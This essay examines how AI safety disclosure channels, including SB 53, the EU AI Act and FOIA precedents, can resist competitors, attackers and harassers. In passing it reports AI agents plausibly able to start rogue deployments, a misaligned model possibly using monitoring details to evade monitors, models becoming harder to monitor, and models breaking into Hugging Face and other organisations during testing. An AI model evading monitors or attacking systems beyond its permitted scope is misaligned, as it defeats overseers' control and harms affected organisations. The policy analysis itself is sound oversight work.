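# Designing AI safety disclosure channels that resist strategic and abusive requesters

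## What AI safety disclosure channels are and who misuses them

An AI safety disclosure channel is any standing route by which an AI laboratory gives safety information to someone outside it, either on request or because a law or promise obliges it to. Such channels exist because laboratories know things about their systems that nobody else does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that oblige frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report some of it. Competitors and hackers can also use channels meant for people who want to check on a laboratory, as can people who want to waste its time or be paid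 to stop.

One safety question is how a laboratory monitors the AI agents that its own staff use. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and frontier developers use them to write code and do research, including research on the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen questions about this practice. Two of the four that the authors would put first are about monitoring. One is which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond to them, and the other is what safeguards it has in place.

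An overseer has good reason to ask for safety disclosures. In a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Detailed answers also let outsiders find faults. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

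A rival laboratory would read the same answer to learn about the work itself, since a description of what the monitors cover also reveals which tasks the agents do, where in the training process they do them and how long they run alone. An attacker would read it to learn what to avoid. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves and which a company can describe without exposing much, from safeguards such as a particular classifier or monitoring set-up, whose details could reveal gaps. A misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could also use those details to evade its monitors.

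A harasser might send forty versions of the same question to waste a company's time. Each version occupies engineers who know the system, as well as security staff and lawyers who must decide what the company can release. The harasser therefore succeeds before the first reply goes out, even if they never read it.

### The kinds of channel

Published safety documents are available to everyone. They include the frameworks in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks, the system cards that accompany new models, and periodic risk reports. Nobody has to ask for them, so nobody can flood the company with requests, but the company cannot choose who reads them. Some of these documents also have a private version. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of a report whose public version had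 passages removed.

Confidential reports go to a regulator. California's law, for example, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, and New York's has a similar requirement. These reports can still become public, because a third party can try to obtain them through a freedom-of-information request, which asks a public body for its records. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a government office that would receive companies' findings about dangerous model abilities. Because of this risk, the proposal includes an exemption for trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because it is kept secret. It also includes a simpler precaution, which is that agencies should not collect details of how a company achieved a capability.

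Incident reports start outside the laboratory, when a user or bystander describes something that went wrong and expects someone to account for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, recommends compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It recommends defining a reportable event narrowly at first, because overly broad criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". This can happen even when everyone reports in good faith, but someone could also exploit broad criteria to bury a real report under many trivial ones.

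Anyone can also write to a company directly, but if the company has no duty to answer, it can decline and the requester can take the matter no further. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 developers to report on their practices against 100 indicators. It gave them four weeks, with up to two more on request, partly so that the developers could vet what they released. Seven agreed, down from fourteen the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy.

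Outside review goes deeper because an independent body sees non-public material at a laboratory and publishes its conclusions, as METR did at the four companies. The public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement of that material, which the laboratory shares trusting that the reviewer won't disclose sensitive details.

During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, an opponent chooses the questions and a court can enforce them. A company may have to hand over records that it would never have published. Bommasani and colleagues cite the American tobacco cases, in which the companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed doubt. It took lawsuits to reveal what the companies knew. The same power is much less attractive when the party using it is a competitor or a claimant who only wants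 a settlement.

### Three kinds of misuse

A strategic requester uses a disclosure channel to gain an advantage unrelated to oversight. The requester may want commercial secrets or knowledge of weaknesses, or may want to burden the recipient, either as an end in itself or to demand something in return for stopping.

These harms call for different defences because they arise at different moments. A trade secret permanently loses its value when a competitor learns it. A disclosed weakness is dangerous mainly until somebody fixes it. The burden on staff comes before the laboratory discloses anything, while they search for records and debate what to remove.

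A measure that works against one kind of misuser often does nothing about another, or makes the problem worse. Redaction keeps secrets from a rival, but somebody has to review every page, which helps a harasser who wants to use up staff time. An embargo keeps a finding private while the laboratory repairs a flaw, but a rival can wait too, and a good training method may still be worth copying in three months. A fee discourages a person who files hundreds of requests. It hardly deters a competitor who would pay far more for the answer, and it is hardest on students and local reporters. Publishing each answer reduces repeated requests but also gives the text to rivals and attackers for free.

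Checking who is asking helps, but a rival can send its question through a consultant. A competitor may also have purely selfish reasons for asking a question that the public badly needs answered. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe a similar problem in automated decisions about jobs, credit and school places, where disclosure meant for one audience ends up serving another when nothing practical separates them. The audiences also overlap, since competitors and applicants are members of the public. Cofone and Strandburg recommend asking what to disclose, to whom and when, instead of whether to disclose. That seems right for laboratories too, although it leaves open how to tell one audience from another.

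### The two errors

Any safeguard will make two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the laboratory will answer a harmful request, and sometimes it will reject, delay or send an empty reply to a legitimate one because the safeguard misclassified it, which is called wrongful refusal. For a given way of telling requests apart, a stricter rule means that the laboratory answers fewer harmful requests but makes more wrongful refusals. Choosing how strict to be requires estimating how common harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

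Wrongly answering a request and wrongly refusing one harm different people. When a laboratory answers a harmful request, it loses the secret or suffers the break-in itself, though an attack can hurt others as well. When it wrongly refuses, the people harmed are mostly outsiders, who go on trusting a safeguard that does not work. The first mistake is also much easier to see, because a leak has a date and usually someone to blame, while an unanswered question leaves no trace of what the answer would have revealed. Cofone and Strandburg note that officials facing a similar imbalance may worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about the less visible harm of holding people unnecessarily. A laboratory's disclosure staff would have strong reasons to worry more about leaks than about wrongful refusals.

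Wrongful refusal is likely to affect the people an oversight system most needs. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot a technology's harms. Few of them have credentials that a cautious gatekeeper would recognise. There is already evidence of something close to wrongful refusal in AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on company terms of service that in effect threaten independent safety researchers with bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent safety research.

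### Why laboratories have an interest in overstating the danger

A company that discloses information risks liability, embarrassment and competition, while the resulting accountability mostly benefits other people. Cofone and Strandburg infer from this that those who hold information "can be expected to overstate the risk" of releasing it. A company can do this sincerely, because it will give more weight to the risks it bears than to benefits that go mostly to others.

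Outsiders have trouble telling when a laboratory exaggerates the security risk of disclosure. Katyal (2019) writes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosing it for examination could destroy the secret. She adds that most companies simply assert secrecy. Security claims are similarly hard to check, because a laboratory can truthfully say that publishing the details of its monitoring would help attackers whether that monitoring is excellent or barely works.

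In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises made in 2023 and 2024. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. But the scores are based only on public evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that security concerns may explain some of the silence, so a zero could reflect either negligence or prudence.

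None of this makes the warnings false, and Cofone and Strandburg say they deserve attention. AI gives a further reason to take them seriously, because a commercial secret can also be a safety matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. If so, publication might have sped up a race between laboratories, which many supporters of transparency would regret. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar worry about publishing how much computing power a company devotes to internal research. But a company protecting its lead would make the same argument, and a reader of the public version cannot tell which explanation carries more weight. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings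 depended on them.

### The trade-offs in the California Report

Bommasani and colleagues list five values that people often say conflict with transparency, and pair each with a way to reduce the conflict.

| Value | How transparency may conflict with it | Their suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Disclosure may reveal personal information | Most of the information they want from developers contains none |
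| Security | Disclosure may reveal vulnerabilities | Publish general risks; tell those who can fix a specific flaw before telling everyone |
| Trade secrets | Disclosure may cost a company its competitive advantage | Publish what competitors already know; give sensitive material to a government that can keep it safe |
| Freedom of expression | A reporting duty may compel speech | Require factual, uncontroversial information without undue burden |
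| Innovation | Reporting may slow progress | Use material that companies already produce for themselves, and avoid duplicate reports |

They go further and argue that the industry "is not at the Pareto frontier", the point at which one value can improve only if another gets worse. For now, companies could therefore become more transparent without giving up security or competitiveness. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the White House promises.

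The claim is a judgement based on the immaturity of the technology and its norms, not on a measurement of the frontier. The support from Wang and colleagues is also less independent than it looks, since Rishi Bommasani is an author of both works and of the transparency index. Still, the index shows that Anthropic disclosed enough to score on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI scored, and on others besides. If a direct competitor can publish that extra information and stay in business, OpenAI's commercial case for withholding it looks weak. The average score also fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but this overstates any decline in disclosure because 55 of the indicators were new and some of the old ones had become stricter.

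The claim is most convincing for general information. OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and it is hard to see what another laboratory would lose by answering the monitoring question in similar detail. The claim applies much less to the exact design of a classifier or the results of an attempt to fool it, where even limited disclosure may involve a real trade-off.

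### How much abuse there is

There is little evidence that requesters have used these channels to abuse AI laboratories. Charnock and colleagues write about what disclosure "could" reveal to competitors and adversaries, and the California Report lists conflicts that may happen. The companies that declined to take part in the transparency index complained of workload or said that the exercise did not suit them, neither of which amounts to harassment. Abuse may be rare because the channels are new and, in many cases, easy to ignore, or victims may not report it. Either way, the evidence does not justify designing a strict screen on the assumption that laboratories already face widespread abuse.

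Much of the argument for particular safeguards therefore rests on older systems with longer records. Freedom-of-information law has dealt for decades with requesters who wear an office down and with businesses that use public records to study their competitors. Software vulnerability disclosure is the closest precedent for information that helps both attackers and defenders. Patent assertion, the business of demanding payment under patents, shows what happens when answering a claim costs more than settling it. Courts have developed rules for showing secret documents to an opponent during discovery. None of these precedents fits perfectly. A public office seldom has a competitor trying to copy its work. A software company can usually fix a flaw with an update, but a laboratory may have no comparable fix for a weakness in a trained model.

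## What AI laws require laboratories to answer, publish and keep confidential

Neither California's AI law nor the European Union's gives people a right to an answer when they ask an AI laboratory a safety question. Both laws require laboratories to disclose a great deal, but through documents with fixed contents or reports to officials, who must keep much of what they learn confidential.

California passed the first of the American laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to these large developers, and only the state's Attorney General can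 sue to collect them.

### What California requires developers to publish

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its response when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors and its security against the theft of model weights. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

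The last of the ten subjects is the risk from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. At least a general answer to the question about how a laboratory monitors its own agents should therefore be public.

SB 53 largely leaves the framework's level of detail to the company, which also chooses its own thresholds. The framework is binding on a large developer, because the Attorney General can seek a fine if the company breaks it. It is therefore worth more than a voluntary promise, but the risk of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

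Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Much of this report is basic information, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this information satisfies the requirement.

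SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban extends beyond the published documents, so it seems to cover an email to a researcher too.

### Writing to a laboratory

The transparency report must include "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer", where a natural person is a human being rather than a company. This item is listed between the developer's web address and the model's release date, which suggests that legislators thought of it more as a contact detail than as a right to information.

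SB 53 does not require the developer to reply to messages, acknowledge them or keep a record of what people ask. An email address or a web form would probably satisfy it, even if messages went to a general customer service inbox.

Answering may even be riskier for the company than ignoring the question. If a researcher asks whether anyone reviews the alerts from an internal monitoring system, a large developer could face a penalty for a careless and misleading reply, but it breaks no rule by leaving the message unopened. The good-faith exception reduces this risk, but a company lawyer would still notice it.

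The law treats some of the developer's own staff much better. A large developer must give employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report serious dangers anonymously, and must update the person who reports each month on its investigation and what it has done. The legislature was evidently willing to require a response to people it thought deserved one. A limited group of employees is also easier to answer than the general public.

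### Reporting an incident to California

California's SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. A report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone tampering with or stealing its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

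Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow definition, but a narrow definition can exclude events that many people would want to hear about. For example, if a model broke into another company's computers during a test and physically hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the break-in led to catastrophic harm or the model had also used a specific kind of deception.

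A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

SB 53 allows Cal OES to review reports from the public but does not require it to, for good reason. The office cannot control how many reports people send, and if it had to review them all, anyone with a script could fill its staff's working week. But the law gives no criteria for choosing which public reports to review, and it does not require the office to tell people whether anyone has read theirs.

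An unread report may also be missing from the statistics. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If Cal OES ignored a thousand reports from the public, the annual report could omit them all and still be accurate. Publishing the number of reports received alongside the number reviewed would fix this without revealing anything sensitive.

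Developers and members of the public can already submit reports confidentially through the reporting portal, which is linked from Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In May 2026 the page did not list the number of reports received.

### What California keeps confidential

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Embarrassment and fear of being sued are not listed as reasons for redaction. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and the developer must keep the original for five years.

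The description of each redaction is useful because a reader who knows that a company has removed a monitoring system's error rate can ask about it elsewhere. The exception weakens this benefit, since a company can argue that even naming the subject would help an attacker. (The larger dispute over whether trade-secret redactions hide safety information comes later.) No official approves redactions in advance, and SB 53 gives nobody an express right to see the original. The five-year retention rule matters mainly because it preserves evidence in case the Attorney General investigates or sues.

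Reports to the state have stronger protection:

| Document | Who may read it | Exempt from California's public-records law? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Everyone, apart from redacted passages | No need, because the developer publishes them |
| Critical safety incident report | Cal OES, which may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies | Yes |
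| Summary of risks from internal use | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | Yes |
| Risk employee's report to the Attorney General | The Attorney General, who may pass it to the same bodies as an incident report | Yes |

California exempts these reports from public records requests, so a competitor cannot obtain a rival's reports that way. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. The exemption covers whole reports and has no end date, so a journalist cannot obtain a redacted version even years later, after the developer has fixed the problem.

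The exemption applies only to California's own records law. If the state passes an incident report to a federal agency, someone could request it from that agency under federal law, and the agency would need a federal ground to refuse. SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and safety before they pass a report on.

The summaries of risks from internal use are the documents most likely to describe how a company monitors its agents. Developers submit them quarterly or on another reasonable schedule. The state gets only a summary of each assessment, which may be much less informative than the full assessment. SB 53's provision for passing reports to other bodies does not mention these summaries, and the annual report does not draw on them, so the public may never learn anything from them, even in aggregate.

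### New York and Illinois

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Officials will hear about incidents sooner, but the reports will contain more guesswork about what happened.

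Illinois's SB 315 does more to change who sees the evidence. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit gives someone outside both the company and the government a reason to read the records behind the published documents. How much that achieves depends on the auditor's access and independence, which a later section discusses.

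### The European Commission's power to demand answers

The European Commission can question an AI laboratory and punish it for a bad answer under the EU AI Act, which regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents. Under *Article 91*, as published by the Commission, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, or for any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance.

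A request from the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it seeks, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong answer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also prompt a request, but it must give reasons showing that access is necessary and proportionate. These conditions force requesters to think about what they need before the laboratory starts searching for it.

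*Article 101*, also in the European Commission's text, allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size. A provider can be fined even if it left something out through carelessness. It can use lawyers to reply but stays responsible for what they send. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine afterwards.

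*Article 78*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities with this power to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, subject to exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may still issue warnings, and they may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

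### Who may complain in Europe

Few people outside the European Commission can start this process. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to individuals and organisations, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties of model providers. A user who believes a laboratory has skipped a required risk assessment cannot report it there.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate route that does cover those duties. It is for downstream providers, companies whose own AI systems are built on somebody else's model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that they must email a signed form, show that they qualify, give reasons and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged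 breach.

That should discourage casual and automated complaints, but it does much less to identify people with a legitimate interest in safety. A business that builds on a laboratory's model would easily qualify, even if it also sells products that compete with the laboratory's own. An academic who studies the same model would not qualify unless they also provided an AI system built on it. There is also a whistleblower tool, but it is for people with inside knowledge, which a laboratory's ordinary critics rarely have.

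### The European requests since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It used them to send requests for information to model providers, the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, did not find the letters simple, despite their title, "Simple request for information". Providers of models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, received extra questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

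The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients. A spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to an AFP story in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had already discussed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises that interview and distinguishes security questions to selected leading laboratories from copyright questions to the larger group. AFP and Borak do not make this distinction, but the extra questions that Mätzler describes are consistent with it.

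According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked laboratories how they protect their models and buildings, and what would stop a person or another AI system from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, whether laboratories follow up the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. An overseer needs these answers, but they would also help someone planning a theft, so it is easy to defend having laboratories submit them in confidence.

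In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The European Commission sent both companies requests about these incidents in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in the Taiwanese news article *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

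The Commission sent more questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. 黃 writes that on 25 November a spokesman refused to disclose the number of incidents but confirmed that each company had received and answered two requests.

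Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests, and a spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc said it was "currently assessing the replies". It had not found either company in breach or fined anyone.

A legal dispute could limit this power. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports disagreement over whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to testing. An unnamed Commission official said it can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and noted that Hugging Face has customers there.

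The official's argument seems sensible for a model that has already attacked someone, but it is less useful for a dangerous test that has not yet gone wrong. Article 91 ties requests for additional information to assessing compliance with the Act, so if testing falls outside the Act, a laboratory could argue that the Commission has no basis for asking about it. OpenAI and Anthropic did answer, so that objection remains untested.

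### Which abuses the rules stop

A rival laboratory gets little from these channels beyond public information. It can write to a competitor, which may ignore the message. It cannot obtain reports through California's records law. In Europe, it might trigger an inquiry into a competitor by complaining as a downstream provider. It would have no right to see the answers, but it could still benefit from the trouble the inquiry caused the competitor.

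An attacker faces the same barriers but could also target the Commission, which now holds, or will soon hold, descriptions of how several leading laboratories protect their models. Stealing those descriptions could be more useful than breaking into any one of the companies. Article 78's rules on cybersecurity and deletion therefore matter as much as the promise of confidentiality. California's need-to-know rule serves a similar purpose, but it applies to the summaries of internal use and not to incident reports.

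A harasser can still send a laboratory forty versions of the same question, but the laboratory can delete them all, and no private person can sue it for doing so. If the harasser moves to the state's portal, Cal OES can decline to review the reports. SB 53 has no reporting fee, identity check or rule about repetition, so the office's only protection is the word "may", which makes review optional. This protects the office's time well enough, but it doesn't help a nurse or programmer whose accurate report is in the same pile. The office can wrongfully refuse that report by leaving it unread, without anyone deciding to refuse it.

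### Which questions go unanswered

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a laboratory's monitoring would catch an agent trying to disable it. The published framework will describe the company's general approach. If the researcher asks for more through the contact mechanism, the company does not have to answer. The summary the company sends to California might contain the answer, but the researcher cannot get that summary through a records request. The Commission could ask the same question and demand a complete reply, but the researcher has no right to make it ask or to read the reply.

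Even the officials depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power, test results and similar matters. They favour strict enforcement, and Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. But the point holds whatever their politics, because a fine for a false answer only deters a company that thinks someone might find out.

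Some of the secrecy also goes further than the danger requires. A detailed account of how a model escaped from a test could help an attacker or a competitor, but the number of escapes would not help either very much. When the Commission withheld that number in November, it may have been protecting a possible investigation. But neither California's annual report nor Articles 78, 91 and 101 of the EU Act guarantee that the public will eventually learn how many such incidents each company has had.

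## Checking who is asking and why

US freedom-of-information law is far more generous to the public than the AI laws of California and Europe. Under the 1966 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), any person, including a foreigner or a company, can request records from a federal agency and sue if it refuses. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *A Citizen's Guide to Using the Freedom of Information Act* says people may ask for any record "for any reason".

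The Supreme Court confirmed in *National Archives and Records Admin. v. Favish* (2004) that agencies cannot withhold a record under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) because of who wants it, and that requesters generally do not have to say why they want it. It made an exception for law-enforcement records whose release would invade someone's privacy. Allan Favish wanted photographs of the death scene of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, and the Court sided with Foster's family. It pointed out that violent criminals often make FOIA requests and could otherwise obtain autopsy records of their own victims. Judges also cannot use FOIA to release a record to one requester and forbid that person to share it. An agency therefore has to decide whether a record is safe for anyone to read.

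A requester's purpose matters mainly for the price, because agencies can charge commercial users more than journalists or academics.

### Who uses a right that is open to everyone

Congress expected journalists to be among the main users of FOIA. To find out who uses it, the law professor Margaret Kwoka asked nearly two dozen agencies for their request logs from 2013. Six sent complete, usable data, which she analysed in *FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016). The request counts below come from the article's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

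| Agency | Requests | Share from commercial requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency | 4,420 | 96% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 9,737 | 79% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 10,167 | 75% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 12,091 | 69% |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,198 | Just over a third |
| Federal Trade Commission | 1,538 | About a third |

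These agencies are not typical of the federal government. In later testimony on fees, Kwoka (2022) estimated that people asking for their own immigration files make about 54% of all requests. But an AI laboratory has more in common with the FDA than with an immigration office, because the laboratory and the FDA both hold technical information about products worth a lot of money.

Many of the commercial requesters were resellers. One of them, FDA News, charged $997 a year for access to the forms on which FDA inspectors record problems at factories, or $117 for a single form. Merck was the only drug company that sent the FDA requests in high volume, and more than 80% of its 373 requests were about other people's requests. If a laboratory published a log of the questions it received, with the names of the people who sent them, its competitors would probably read that too.

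The public paid for nearly all of this. Kwoka (2016), in *Inside FOIA, Inc.*, reports that the FDA spent $33.6 million on FOIA work in 2013, of which commercial requesters paid $328,438, or about 1%. They paid nothing for more than 40% of their requests. Kwoka argues that this demand may crowd out journalists and watchdogs, although a Jotwell reviewer considers that point more contested than the rest.

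Sorting requesters by type did not work well either. The SEC classed as news media a company called SECProbes, which sent 2,498 requests, about a fifth of the agency's total. Kwoka looked into the company online and concluded that it belonged in the commercial category. All other news media requesters sent only 309 requests, so any special treatment for journalists would have gone mostly to SECProbes.

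### What investors gain from asking

Some requesters want information to trade on, which is legal. Gargano, Rossi and Wermers (2015), in *The Freedom of Information Act and the Race Towards Information Acquisition*, obtained the FDA's logs of 176,734 requests through their own FOIA request. They found 529 requests from large investment firms about companies listed on American stock exchanges, and compared each firm's holdings before and after its request.

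The firms bought more of the stock in 155 cases, sold some in 162 and kept their position in 212. In the quarter after a purchase, the stocks returned an average of 5.26 percentage points more than a standard model of market risk would predict. After a sale, they returned 3.09 points less than predicted. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.018).

General skill at picking stocks is unlikely to explain the profits firms make on trades that accompany their FOIA requests. Gargano and colleagues compared these trades with the same firm's trades in the same stock during quarters when it had not filed a request, and with its trades in other stocks during the same quarter. The trades that came with a request did better in both comparisons. However, a firm probably files a request when it is already researching a company closely, and the rest of that research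 could account for some of the profit.

One of their examples shows how little a request can cost. On 23 December 2011, an employee of the hedge fund SAC Capital asked the FDA for any warnings it had sent to Charles River Laboratories, a drug-research company whose share price had fallen sharply. Five days later the FDA sent three old inspection reports and charged $35.50. SAC more than tripled its holding during that quarter, to 240,000 shares, and on 10 January the share price jumped 17%. The reports contained no recent bad news, which may have been what SAC wanted to know. Investors still use the method. Law Street Media's *How Hedge Funds Use FOIA to Track FDA's Regulatory Aftermath* describes a newer batch of requests about three companies, including Charles River.

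An agency can inform a requester without releasing any records. In *Inside FOIA, Inc.*, Kwoka reports that companies checking a possible business partner ask the SEC for its investigative files. The SEC's chief FOIA officer, Barry Walters, said they learn at least as much from a reply that no records exist as from the records themselves. A laboratory that truthfully answers "we have no records of such an incident" also gives an investor or a rival useful information. If it usually gives that answer, it reveals something when it declines to comment.

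Investors who trade on safety records show that such a record can be worth money to someone with no interest in oversight, and that it is worth more while few other people have it. These investors are not necessarily doing harm, and they may make share prices more accurate.

### Publishing every answer

An agency can remove that advantage by giving the answer to everyone. In 2015, seven agencies or parts of agencies began a six-month trial of "release to one, release to all", a policy of posting online the records they sent to any requester. According to the Project On Government Oversight, agencies had previously posted records online only after at least three requests for them.

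Some journalists objected to immediate publication, because a reporter may spend months arguing for a document that competitors then get at the same moment. Jason Leopold, then an investigative reporter at Vice News, is quoted in the Benton Institute's *DOJ official* as saying it "would absolutely hurt" journalists' ability to report on what they had obtained. *DOJ Agnostic on Timing for Publishing FOIA'd Documents* (2015) reports that the Justice Department had no position on whether the first requester should get a head start.

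A survey the following year found more support than these complaints suggest. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2016) reported that 79.7% of the more than 100 journalists surveyed backed the policy, including 57.9% who did so only with conditions, such as a delay before publication, typically of between a day and a month.

Delaying public release to give the requester a head start would also help investors, because FOIA does not let an agency offer the delay only to people with good motives. SAC's shares in Charles River jumped 13 days after the FDA replied, so a month's exclusive access would have preserved SAC's whole advantage. A laboratory is free to give a head start only to requesters who promise to publish, but it would then have to decide whose promise to believe.

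Publishing records in advance avoids the question of who asked first. The EPA estimated that 80% of its requests were for a particular property's environmental records, mostly from consultants checking a site before a sale. It built a search tool called MyProperty that gives everyone the same results without a request. Kwoka favours this approach over restricting commercial requesters because it meets their demand cheaply and frees staff to handle other people's requests.

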